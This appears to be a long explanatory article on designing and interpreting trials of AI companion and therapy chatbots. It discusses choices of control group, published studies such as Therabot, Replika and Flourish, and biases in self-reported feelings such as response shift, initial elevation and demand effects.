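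The trial's main outcomes included mindfulness and critical thinking, and neither improved more in the mindfulness group. Well-being rose in both groups, and the difference between them was 2.0 points on a scale from 14 to 70, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.7. Positive and negative feelings did not differ significantly either. Noone and Hogan note that two earlier studies found that Headspace improved well-being or positive mood, but one compared it with a waiting list and the other with a poorly matched activity.

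Their own result is too imprecise to show that the course has no effect. Well-being scores had an SD of about 7 points, so the interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7 SD and includes a substantial benefit. Only 71 of the original 91 students returned for the final tests. About a third of the 91 had not completed a single session, and people who don't follow a course will usually score much like people given its sham.

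### When the sham works too

Defenders of meditation can reasonably reply to results like this one that the sham may include the part of meditation that works. Sitting still with closed eyes and breathing slowly is much of what a beginner does in a mindfulness class. Noone and Hogan accept that the breathing exercise may have helped their control group, and suggest adding a group that listens to audiobooks, which aren't presented as a way to relax. The Health Enhancement Program has the same problem, since exercise can improve mood.

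Using several control groups lets researchers separate the sources of a benefit. Suppose mood rises by 1 point among people who carry on as usual, 3 points with an evening audiobook, 7 points with a sham breathing exercise and 8 points with the invented coaching app. A quiet evening routine then accounts for 2 points of the app's 7-point advantage over carrying on as usual. The breathing, together with the expectation that it will be relaxing, accounts for another 4, and whatever is specific to the app accounts for the remaining 1.

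These numbers would support the claim that the app helps people, but not that they need an AI to get most of the benefit, since a free recording would give them 7 of the 8 points. The company might answer that people soon tire of recordings but will keep talking to a chatbot. That could be true, but testing it would require a longer trial.

It is harder to decide what a sham companion should leave out. If the product's purpose is to listen, a neutral chatbot that listens politely delivers part of the treatment. A small difference between the two could mean that both help or that neither does, and only another group with no chatbot can show which.

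### AI against a waiting list or no app

The first trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI compared it with a waiting list. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed the chatbot, Therabot, from written dialogues in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the trial recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder; 106 could use Therabot at once and received daily prompts for four weeks, while 104 had to wait eight weeks for it. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points on the waiting list, on a scale from 0 to 27.

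The estimated effect on depression is therefore 3.5 points. Without the chatbot, the waiting-list group improved 43% as much as the Therabot group. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gave most prominence to the 51% average fall in Therabot users' depression symptoms. That figure is a change from the users' own starting point, not a difference from the waiting-list group.

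Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, told Dartmouth that its results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial had no therapy group, so this compares its participants with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill and may have joined for different reasons. Therabot's participants came through advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau summarize the trial and call for studies with an active control and with in-person therapy of similar length.

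Therabot users also had human supervision. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies. The trial therefore compared a supervised chatbot with waiting. It is good evidence that people who would otherwise be waiting can improve with such a system, but it provides little evidence about whether supervised Therabot would help them more than a workbook, a support group or the same chatbot without supervision.

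Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish with healthy students. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to use the app or go without it for six weeks. Its chatbot, Sunnie, talks to users about their mood and suggests activities, such as writing down three good things or giving someone a compliment. The researchers asked students in the app group to use it at least two days a week. They call the control group a waiting list, but describe it as students continuing with their colleges' existing support, which is closer to usual life.

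After six weeks, the app group reported more positive affect than the control group, a difference of 0.33 SD. They also reported a greater increase in calm, the sort of benefit the invented coaching app promises. Feeling good more often is a separate outcome from feeling bad less often, and the app had no significant effect on negative affect, depression, anxiety or stress.

The Flourish study also shows how a before-and-after study without a control group can overstate a benefit or miss one. Loneliness fell in both groups as the semester went on, so the change among app users alone would have made Flourish look more effective than it was. Flourishing, a broad measure that includes purpose and relationships, stayed level in the app group but fell slightly in the control group, a benefit that researchers would have missed if they had followed only app users.

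Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that without an active control they cannot rule out that students responded to feeling supported, or gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish, and a third, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises it and holds shares in it. The paper cites students' written comments in support of the app, and many of them described feeling better. But students given a pleasant journal to fill in might have written similar things.

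*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a working paper by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), describes several earlier loneliness experiments led by De Freitas. In one, adults talked for 15 minutes a day to a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. After a week, 314 people remained in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group.

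Loneliness averaged 36.6 out of 100 before the conversations and 30.7 after them. The ratings after the chats were significantly lower than the control group's on four of the seven days. Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest this may be because the daily questions felt caring. The main comparison is between ratings made just after a conversation and ratings that followed no conversation, so it is better evidence that each chat brought relief than that people had a less lonely week.

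### AI against videos, games and journals

In another of De Freitas's experiments, run in 2023 with a model from the older GPT-3 family, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, using YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points in the chatbot group. The table shows the changes in the other groups and the chatbot's advantage over each. The advantages and their approximate 95% intervals are calculated from the averages and test results in the working paper.

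| Other activity | Change in loneliness | Extra fall with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | +4.9 | 11.7 (6.9 to 16.5) |
| YouTube | −3.1 | 3.7 (−1.0 to 8.4) |
| Talking to a stranger | −7.1 | −0.4 (−6.9 to 6.2) |

These data illustrate Tappin's argument. The chatbot clearly beat doing nothing, partly because sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that it also beat YouTube and worked about as well as talking to a stranger, but these figures don't establish either conclusion. The interval for the comparison with YouTube includes zero, and the interval for the comparison with a stranger is wide enough to include a clear advantage for either the chatbot or the stranger.

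The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about what the survey had asked, though they report similar results with those people included. Tappin objects that excluding people because of answers they gave after the treatment can bias the comparison. Assignment to talk to a stranger wasn't fully random either, because anyone who waited more than a minute for a partner went into another group, where a chatbot pretended to be human.

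A longer trial compared a companion chatbot with a better-matched activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play the *New York Times* word games, including Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups typed words alone on a phone or computer, found something new each day and saw advertisements for subscriptions. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and both groups did their assigned activity an average of 6.6 days a week. The trial tests whether a companion does more for someone's social life than another pleasant daily habit.

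Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. But Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, though not after three. The chatbot might have encouraged them to seek people out, or it might have left them wanting something it could not give. The questionnaire measured only whether they wanted someone to talk to, so the scores fit either explanation.

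Few companions have been tested this fairly, but a trial of this size would usually miss a difference below about 0.45 SD. The result is evidence against Replika having a large effect on loneliness in either direction over three weeks. It doesn't rule out a smaller one. The volunteers also had not sought out a companion, and people who choose Replika because they are lonely might respond differently.

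Comparisons with journalling have given mixed results. According to Tappin, a third experiment in the published version of De Freitas's study found that people felt less lonely after talking to GPT-4 than after a journalling exercise. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) compared the two over two weeks and found no such advantage.

### AI against another person

Li's trial compared a chatbot with another person, which is the comparison that matters most for the idea of AI as company. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks. Some texted a first-year student they did not know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one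 sentence about their day. All the students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15.

Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Students who texted Sam exchanged eight to ten messages a day but ended up about as lonely as those who wrote a single sentence in a journal. The journal was a minimal control that took far less time than the chatbot, so it should have been easy to outperform.

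Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journalling, according to UBC Psychology. A trial that measured only mood after each session would have found a benefit, and a trial without the peer group would have missed the better alternative. The Sam trial lasted two weeks, which also helps to reconcile its result with De Freitas's, since a conversation can relieve loneliness for an hour without changing how lonely someone is after two weeks.

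In the messages, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed more empathy towards a person than towards Sam. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it in order to feel that they matter. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because the researchers did not randomly vary how much support students could give.

There are other explanations for why texting a peer helped more than talking to a chatbot. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness than talking to an AI chatbot* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and that a third of the students in the peer group later exchanged contact details. A real acquaintance on campus can lead to a study group or a party, so the benefit may have come partly from the relationships that grew out of the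 texting. That is a reason for a university to choose peers when deciding how to help new students, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret for a researcher who wants to know whether words from a machine comfort people less than the same words from a human.

The answer may also differ for people with fewer options. Most of Li's students were not very lonely at the start, and they lived among thousands of possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC Psychology that companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. For someone who has nobody to text, texting a peer is not a realistic alternative to the chatbot. But a charity that could arrange a weekly call from a volunteer should compare the chatbot with that call.

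### AI against a different chatbot

Researchers can also compare chatbots that use the same model but behave differently. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,381 people spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses. The third chatbot helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, and loneliness rose by 0.5 among its users, which was not a significant change.

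The companion outperformed the assistant by 6.6 points, or 0.38 SD. Because all three groups typed to the same model, something in the companion's manner probably caused the difference. People also felt more heard by the companion, rating it 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25. But the researchers had told the assistant to avoid personal interaction, whereas ordinary assistants often respond warmly to distress, so the result is good evidence that warmth matters during a short chat but weak evidence that Replika would relieve loneliness better than ChatGPT.

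The largest of these trials gave the control group the same chatbot but a different topic. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recruited 2,302 people to match the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Around 95% of participants completed a follow-up two to three weeks later.

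Three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Immediately after the conversation, well-being among those who had discussed a problem was slightly lower than in the control group, by 0.09 on a score that combined several questionnaires (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). With so many participants, this is fairly strong evidence that one session of personal advice brings no sizeable lasting gain over a chat about hobbies.

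The trial does not show whether either conversation was better than none. Well-being rose briefly after the hobby chats and then returned to about where it had started, but nobody in the trial went without a chatbot. The hobby group also received some of the treatment, because GPT-4o gave them suggestions too, and 60% of them said they had followed its advice. They may have tried a new recipe or joined a climbing club, which could improve someone's mood as much as advice about a manager.

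The same limit applies to the figures on harm. In each condition, about 6 to 8% of people moved above the clinical threshold on a two-question screen for depression or anxiety, or worsened by at least 2 points. The rates were similar whether people had discussed their problems or their hobbies, so personal advice did not appear to be riskier. But without a group that had no conversation, we cannot tell whether the chatbot caused any of this deterioration or whether as many people would have got worse over those weeks anyway. The researchers had also added a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies, a protection that people may not have when they use a chatbot at home.

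The choice of chatbot control can change the result. Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to some participants' personal details and earlier answers. At follow-up, well-being in this group was slightly higher (by 0.05) than among people who received advice without personalisation, but practically the same as in the hobby group. A developer could cite the first comparison to justify adding personalisation, but not to claim that personalised advice makes people happier than an ordinary chat.

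### Choosing for the invented app

The makers of the coaching app could start by asking likely customers what they did on each of the past seven evenings. Suppose the answers suggest that, without the app, 60% would go on much as people on the waiting list did, 25% would journal and 15% would text a peer. Given the earlier gains of 1, 5 and 9 points for these alternatives, the average gain without the app would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 9 = 3.2 points. The app's effect compared with that mixture is 8 − 3.2 = +4.8 points.

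This estimate is rough because it assumes that people who would choose to journal gain as much from it as people whom researchers tell to journal, and they may well gain more. The average also doesn't show that 15% would lose a point by giving up their evening texts. The company could reduce that harm by having the app suggest messaging a friend first, and then test whether users do so.

A sensible trial of this app would have at least three groups: one that gets the app, one that carries on with usual life, and one that gets a recorded breathing exercise with the same 9 p.m. reminder. Comparing the app with usual life would show whether it helps at all, and comparing it with the recording would show whether the AI adds anything. If the company also wants to sell the app as a remedy for loneliness, it should add a group that texts a peer, because the results from Li's students suggest that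 a chatbot is most likely to fall short there. Each extra group costs money, and a better alternative leaves a smaller difference for the trial to detect.

Druart and colleagues (2026) plan to review the controls that chatbot trials have used. Until such a review is available, anyone reading a claim about an emotional chatbot will have to look up what the control group did.

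## Measuring feelings by asking people

Even with a good control group, researchers still have to measure how people feel, and most of the trials described so far used questionnaires. A person's score can change while the feeling stays the same, because people learn new words, use the scale differently, misremember the week or get used to the questions.

### What the common questionnaires ask

| Questionnaire | What people rate | Score | Period |
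|---|---|---|---|
| PANAS (Positive and Negative Affect Schedule) | Ten positive and ten negative words, such as "excited" and "nervous", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) | Separate averages or totals for positive and negative affect | Researchers choose, from this moment to the past few weeks |
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Nine symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) | 0 to 27 | Past two weeks |
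| GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) | Seven symptoms of anxiety, such as trouble relaxing, from 0 to 3 | 0 to 21 | Past two weeks |
| WHO-5 (World Health Organization Well-Being Index) | Five statements about feeling well, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time) | Total multiplied by 4, so 0 to 100 | Past two weeks |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often people have each of 20 feelings, such as being left out, from 1 (never) to 4 (always) | 20 to 80 | None stated |

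The questionnaires that ask about the past two weeks suit a four-week trial. At the end of week four they cover only the second half of the trial, but after one week they would also cover the seven days before it began. The PANAS also works if researchers ask about a short period. Scores on the UCLA scale probably change more slowly, because people may answer about their lives in general. But loneliness scores fell within two weeks among the Canadian students who texted a peer, so a month can be long enough.

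A questionnaire can also miss the feeling that matters. The positive words in the PANAS are mostly energetic and don't include "calm", so a user of the invented coaching app could become much calmer without scoring any higher. A longer version includes "calm", "relaxed" and "at ease", which Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) used to measure serenity in *Bias in Self-Reports*. One of the five WHO-5 statements is about feeling calm and relaxed. If a user's answer to it rises by one step and her other answers stay the same, her score rises by 4 points out of 100. That is less than the 10 points treated as a meaningful change in *WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, a guide from TAO Connect, a company that sells online mental health tools.

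One way to judge the size of a change in depression or anxiety is to ask patients whether they feel any different. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, an analysis of depression trials, reports that patients who felt slightly better had improved by about 2 points more on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 than those who felt the same. But a cut-off based on the scores did not match the patients' answers in over a quarter of cases.

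One person's score has to change by several points before we can rule out ordinary fluctuation. *Group metacognitive therapy for students with anxiety* used 4 points on the GAD-7 and 6 on the PHQ-9 as the smallest detectable change, while *Psychiatric hospitalization as a site of stigma reduction* counted a PHQ-9 improvement of 5 points as meaningful. A company that picked its threshold after seeing the results could choose whichever made more users appear to have improved. Healthy users also have little room to improve on a list of symptoms. Someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 2 can improve by at most 2 points but can get much worse.

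Questionnaires about dependence on AI are newer. Mitchell and colleagues list scales for compulsive or excessive chatbot use, unhealthy emotional attachment and behavioural dependency. These are awkward to use in a trial, because participants have no attachment to the app before they start using it, and the control group never uses it. Researchers can compare two versions of the app, or ask both groups about AI in general. A four-week trial may also be too short, because people usually come to rely more on a product when they start using it, and the worrying cases are those in which reliance keeps growing.

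### What mindfulness questionnaires measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is named after. It can be hard to establish, as it is for mindfulness. Van Dam and colleagues list nine questionnaires, published between 2001 and 2013, that divide mindfulness into between one and five components.

The most cited mindfulness questionnaire is the Mindful Attention Awareness Scale. People rate 15 statements about being inattentive or on autopilot, from 1 (almost always) to 6 (almost never), and a higher average counts as more mindful (Laeequddin, Waheed and Sahay, 2023, *Measuring Mindfulness in Business School Students*). The scale therefore measures how rarely people think their attention lapses. The same researchers gave it to 221 students at an Indian business school, along with a scale based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of mindfulness, which is closer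 to curiosity and openness to new things. Students who scored as more mindful on one scale tended to score as less mindful on the other.

Training can change how people read the questions. An untrained person who says she often notices her heartbeat may be worrying about it, while a meditator may mean that she can watch it calmly. Someone who has never paid close attention to her own mind may not know how often it wanders. Van Dam and colleagues cite a study in which experienced meditators scored as less mindful than binge drinkers. They also cite evidence that the items on some questionnaires relate to each other differently in meditators and non-meditators, and before and after a course. In another study, mindfulness scores rose both after a meditation course and after an active control that taught no meditation.

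The ReSource Project, a nine-month study in Germany, compared three kinds of mental training, each taught in a three-month course. *Differential Effects of Attention-, Compassion-, and Socio-Cognitively Based Mental Practices* (Hildebrandt, McCall and Singer, 2017) analysed questionnaires from its 332 participants, none of whom had meditated before. The attention course mainly involved following the breath and scanning the body. The compassion course taught loving-kindness meditation, and participants also talked to a partner each day about something difficult and something they were grateful for. In the third course, people practised observing their thoughts and taking other perspectives. A control group only answered the questionnaires.

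The table shows how much more people's scores rose than the control group's when they took either the attention or the compassion course first.

| Score | After the attention course | After the compassion course |
|---|---|---|
| Observing experience (8 to 40) | +1.32 | +0.60 (not significant) |
| Acting with awareness (8 to 40) | +0.41 (not significant) | +2.80 |
| Kindness to oneself (1 to 5) | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.23 |
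| Seeing one's troubles as part of being human (1 to 5) | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.34 |

The researchers did not expect the result in the second row. "Acting with awareness" measures paying attention, but scores rose after the compassion course and not after the attention course. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that loving-kindness practice may also train attention, since people have to hold an image or a wish in mind. They also note that every item on this scale describes a failing. People who had learned to be kinder to themselves may have judged the same lapses less harshly, so their scores could have risen without any improvement in attention.

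The table as a whole can be read more favourably, because different scores rose after different courses, and mostly those the teaching would be expected to raise. If participants had simply wanted to please the researchers, every score might have risen after every course. But people might also agree more with statements that resemble what their teachers have been telling them for three months, so the questionnaires alone can't show whether participants gained a new ability or a new way of talking. Hildebrandt and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew what they had learned and that the questionnaires were close to the practices.

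A coaching tool carries the same risk. The invented app might teach a user to call her racing heart "energy" instead of "nerves". If she later rates herself as less nervous, she may have come to experience the sensation differently, which would be successful reappraisal, or she may no longer think "nervous" is the right word. In the ReSource data, people's ratings of how well they describe their experience rose slightly after the two courses with daily partner conversations, but not after the attention course, which had none. An evening chat about feelings could easily raise those ratings too. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the questionnaire's wording out of the app and adding questions about particular events, such as how many nights the user lay awake for over an hour.

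### When a rating of 6 becomes a 4

Response shift is a change in how someone understands or uses a rating scale. For example, a user of the invented app is behind with her rent. In the first week she rates her distress as 6 out of 10, where 10 means losing the flat. In the third week her sister has a car accident and spends two nights in intensive care before recovering. The user now knows a much worse kind of fear. She still lies awake over the rent for just as long, and it feels just as bad, but she rates her distress as 4.

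Suppose her distress over the rent has a fixed strength of 60. If the worst distress she can imagine is 100, her rating is 10 × 60 ÷ 100 = 6. After the accident raises the worst she can imagine to 150, she rates the same distress 10 × 60 ÷ 150 = 4. Researchers without a control group would credit the app with a two-point improvement.

Random assignment should stop accidents like this from biasing a trial, but not shifts that the treatment itself causes. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, note that some treatments may change how people rate their feelings. If the app described severe panic attacks in vivid detail, its users might start to rate the same anxiety lower, and this would happen only in the app group. The shift can also hide a benefit, because a user who learns to recognise anxiety may report more of it while feeling better.

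One check is a retrospective baseline, in which researchers ask people in week four to rate how distressed they were at the start, using the scale as they would use it today. The user with the rent arrears would rate her starting distress as 4, the same as her present distress, so her scores would no longer show an improvement. But this check relies on memory, and someone who believes the app worked may remember her starting distress as worse than it was and rate it 7.

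Anchoring vignettes avoid that problem. These are short descriptions of fictional people, whom participants rate on the same scale as themselves. One might describe Daniel, who lies awake for two hours most nights over a debt but gets to work on time. If a user gives Daniel a 6 in week one and a 4 in week four, her use of the scale has changed, because his description is the same. The method assumes that people judge themselves and Daniel by the same standard, which might not hold if an app taught them to judge only themselves more leniently.

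The third check, a test of measurement invariance, uses the questionnaire answers themselves. Statisticians model each answer roughly as *a* + *b* × the person's underlying anxiety, where *a* is the item's starting level and *b* is how strongly the answer rises with anxiety. They then test whether *a* and *b* stay the same over time and between groups. Suppose app users give lower answers about trouble relaxing in week four than people with the same underlying anxiety gave in week one. Either the phrase now means something different to them, or the app has helped with that symptom in particular. The test would miss a shift that lowered all seven GAD-7 answers together, because that looks just like a fall in anxiety, but vignettes could still reveal it.

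### Remembered weeks and sampled moments

The invented app's claim is about calmness over the fourth week, which people rate from memory when the week ends. What they remember may not be a plain average of what they felt. In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman reported that patients' memories of a painful medical examination depended heavily on its worst moment and its last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it took. Memories of ordinary weeks also seem to differ from a plain average. In *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, a study of more than 1,600 people, the emotions that people recalled at the end of a week differed from the average of their daily reports.

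Experience sampling relies less on memory. Researchers send a few short questions to people's phones several times a day and ask how they feel at that moment. Random timing matters, as the earlier example shows. The app in that example raised a user's mood for an hour each evening but lowered it slightly for the rest of the day. A question straight after each session would show a gain of 10 points, but questions at random times would show an average loss of about 0.3 points (the daily total of −5 spread over 16 waking hours).

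Asking people questions frequently can also make the results less accurate. Stone and colleagues describe a study of 706 American adults in which the time people took to answer fell by 32% over a week. Much of that drop may have come from practice, which is harmless, but in another study they cite, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. People also skip prompts, and if they do so mainly when they are upset, the remaining answers will make them seem happier than they are. It seems less likely that the questions themselves change how people feel. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* tested this over seven days and found no systematic rise or fall in reported emotion.

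Remembered feelings still matter. They probably influence whether a user keeps the app or recommends it to a friend, and they are part of how she sees her own life. But if people remember a better week while the feelings they reported during it did not improve, the company can truthfully say only that people remember a calmer week, not that they felt calmer at the time.

### Why first answers tend to look worse

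People often report more distress the first time they answer a set of questions than they do later, even with no obvious reason to feel better. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues tested this in four experiments by having people start at different times. In one, law graduates who first answered a week after their bar exam reported 0.84 SD more morning anxiety than graduates who had been keeping a daily diary. The exam was over for everyone, and the late starters had no evident reason to be more anxious. Only 23 people started late, however, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

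Anvari and colleagues ran larger experiments online. In the first, with 1,856 people in the final analysis, they randomly assigned about half to answer on two successive days and the rest to answer only on the second day. On the second day, anxiety on a scale from 1 to 5 averaged 2.36 among people answering for the first time and 2.02 among those answering again, a difference of 0.33 SD. Negative affect on the PANAS differed by 0.26 SD. When the surveys were two weeks apart, the effect was smaller, at 0.12 SD on the GAD-7 and 0.13 SD on the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts.

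With drift like this, a company that asked its users the same anxiety questions two days in a row could report a 14% fall in anxiety from an app that did nothing. Over two weeks, the drift was 0.6 points on the GAD-7 and 0.7 on the PHQ-8, about a third of the 2-point difference between patients who feel slightly better and those who feel the same. In one of the depression trials behind that 2-point figure, patients who said they felt no different also improved on the PHQ-9, by 0.95 points between the first two assessments, then by 0.42 and 0.22. Treatment may explain some of this improvement, and so may natural recovery among people who joined the trial at a low point.

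The effect does not always appear. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (Cerino, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) analysed seven experience-sampling studies and found no reliable drift in negative affect. Anvari and colleagues object that, because those comparisons followed the same people over time, real changes in mood could have masked the effect. *No Initial Elevation on Personality Self-Reports in an Online Convenience Sample* (Anvari, Arslan and colleagues) did not find the effect on personality questionnaires either. Ratings of calmness also seem to be little affected. In the second of the large online experiments, people who had rated their serenity the day before differed from newcomers by only 0.04 SD, which was not significant.

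That experiment also hints at the cause. Both groups first answered the anxiety questions on the second day, and their scores did not differ significantly, even though one group had already taken a survey about serenity. Taking the earlier survey had apparently not made people less anxious. The cause may be having seen the same questions before, but nobody has yet established why that would have an effect.

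A control group removes most of the problem, because its scores should drift by about as much as the app group's. This only works if both groups answer the same questions equally often. If only app users get a daily mood check, by week four they will have had more practice at answering than the control group. In De Freitas's week-long loneliness trial, chatbot users gave two ratings a day and the control group gave one, which may have slightly favoured the chatbot on the first day. Shrout and colleagues suggest dropping people's first reports or letting them practise beforehand.

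### What only the person can tell us

Despite these problems, there is no better evidence for some questions than what people say about their own feelings. A pounding heart can accompany terror or delight, and someone who looks composed may be miserable. Software that estimates feelings from text has the same difficulty, because its makers have to check its estimates against something, usually people's own reports. Van Dam and colleagues similarly argue that researchers would need accurate outside evidence of what someone is experiencing to prove that meditation makes people better at observing their own minds.

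Self-reports also change with events as expected. The law graduates' evening anxiety, excluding their first answers, generally rose as the exam approached and fell sharply once it was over. People's answers also don't just reflect their mood at the time. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers improved or worsened people's moods and then asked about their jobs. A better mood lowered ratings of work overload by about 3 points, and a worse mood lowered ratings of support from colleagues by 2, but most other answers did not change.

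The user of the invented app can say better than anyone else whether she feels calm tonight. She is less reliable about how calm she was on Tuesday, and less reliable still about whether the app made the difference, because she can't observe how she would have felt that month without it. Researchers should therefore ask her how she feels, but use the comparison between groups to judge the app's effect.

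### A set of measures for the invented app

| Measure | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Calmness over the past week, 0 to 100 | Start, week 4, three months | Tests the app's main claim |
| "Calm", "relaxed" and "at ease", 1 to 5, at five random times a day | The week before the start, and week 4 | Shows whether moments improved as well as memories |
| GAD-7 and PHQ-9 | Start, week 4, three months | Detects changes in symptoms, including worsening |
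| WHO-5 | Start, week 4, three months | Covers well-being beyond calmness |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Start, week 4, three months | Detects a social cost or benefit |
| A scale for dependence on AI in general | Start, week 4, three months | Shows whether reliance keeps growing |
| Two vignettes, which people rate for calmness | Start and week 4 | Detects a change in how people use the scale |
| Retrospective rating of calmness at the start | Week 4 | Gives a second check on the same problem |

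Both groups should answer every question on the same schedule and outside the app. A practice round a few days before the start would keep some of the first-report drift out of the results. The wording should stay the same throughout, since even small changes can affect the answers. In an exercise study, *Do you truly feel pleasant?*, people reported feeling better when asked a positively phrased question than a negatively phrased one.

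The calmness rating and the four established questionnaires total 42 questions, which is a manageable number for participants to answer three times in a trial. The phone prompts are a heavier burden, with 105 ratings in each of the two weeks. If participants drop out because of the prompts, the researchers could cut them to three a day before giving up random timing. The researchers also need someone to read PHQ-9 answers the day they come in, because the ninth question is about thoughts of death or self-harm.

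The company should decide beforehand how it will interpret conflicting results. If remembered calmness rises by 5 points more in the app group than in the control group, and the sampled moments improve too, the claim has good support. If the app group also starts rating the people in the vignettes as 5 points calmer, the company has probably changed how its users fill in the scale, and it should not advertise the result as increased calm.

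## Separating real change from expectation and the wish to please

A user's rating can rise even if she uses the scale the same way as before and the coaching does very little. Suppose people given the invented app rate themselves 5 points calmer than the control group after four weeks. One point might come from the exercises. Another 2 might come from hope, because users who believe in the app worry less about the night ahead and so feel calmer. The last 2 might come from politeness, if users who feel no calmer guess what the researchers want to find and rate themselves accordingly.

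The hope is an expectancy effect, a real change in feeling that comes from believing in the treatment. The politeness is a demand effect, which changes people's answers but not their feelings. A user who is calmer because of hope still feels better, so the company can fairly count those 2 points as a benefit. The points that come from politeness are measurement error and don't benefit users.

*Optimizing Expectations Leads to Enhanced Efficacy of a Mindfulness‐Based Intervention* describes a trial that tried to raise people's expectations before a single mindfulness session. The session then worked better for those who had expected little of it. But telling people that an exercise works also tells them which answer to give, so this result may partly reflect politeness.

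### Orne and the good subject

Psychologists were complaining in 1908 that participants cheerfully report whatever the investigator hopes to hear. Martin Orne of Harvard Medical School quoted that complaint at the start of *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), the paper that made the problem widely known. He had observed that volunteers will carry out dull and unpleasant tasks for a researcher. According to Corneille and Lush's *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, he concluded that most participants want to help science and assume their task has a purpose, so they look for signs of what the study is about and try to be good subjects.

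Orne called these signs demand characteristics. The term covers anything that could help a participant work out the hypothesis, including campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the researcher's manner and the procedure itself. He wrote that if researchers give a test twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student" will realise that the researchers expect a change. The same is true of a trial that asks people how calm they are, gives them an app that promises calm and then asks again.

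Corneille and Lush distinguish three ways in which a willing participant can produce the expected result. She can fake it, by ticking 7 when she feels like a 5. She can deliberately use her imagination to produce the feeling, as readers do with a novel. Or she can produce the feeling without realising she is doing so, an ability they call phenomenological control. They cite an experiment in which people tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt. In later interviews, about 30% of them said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

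Strictly speaking, only a faked answer is a demand effect. A cue from the researchers can also create a real experience, so showing that people responded to a cue does not prove that they felt nothing.

### How far a hint moves people's answers

In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Nicholas Coles and colleagues combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers had deliberately varied what participants knew or believed about the study's hypothesis. On average, this moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 SD (95% interval 0.12 to 0.31). That is nearly as large as the 0.25 SD effect in the first trial of the invented app.

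Demand effects average 0.21 SD towards the hypothesis but vary widely. A new study of the same kind could plausibly find a shift anywhere from 0.46 SD against the hypothesis to 0.89 SD towards it. Some participants guess the hypothesis wrongly, and others resent being steered and do the opposite. Demand can therefore hide a real benefit or create the appearance of one, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting 0.21 SD from their results.

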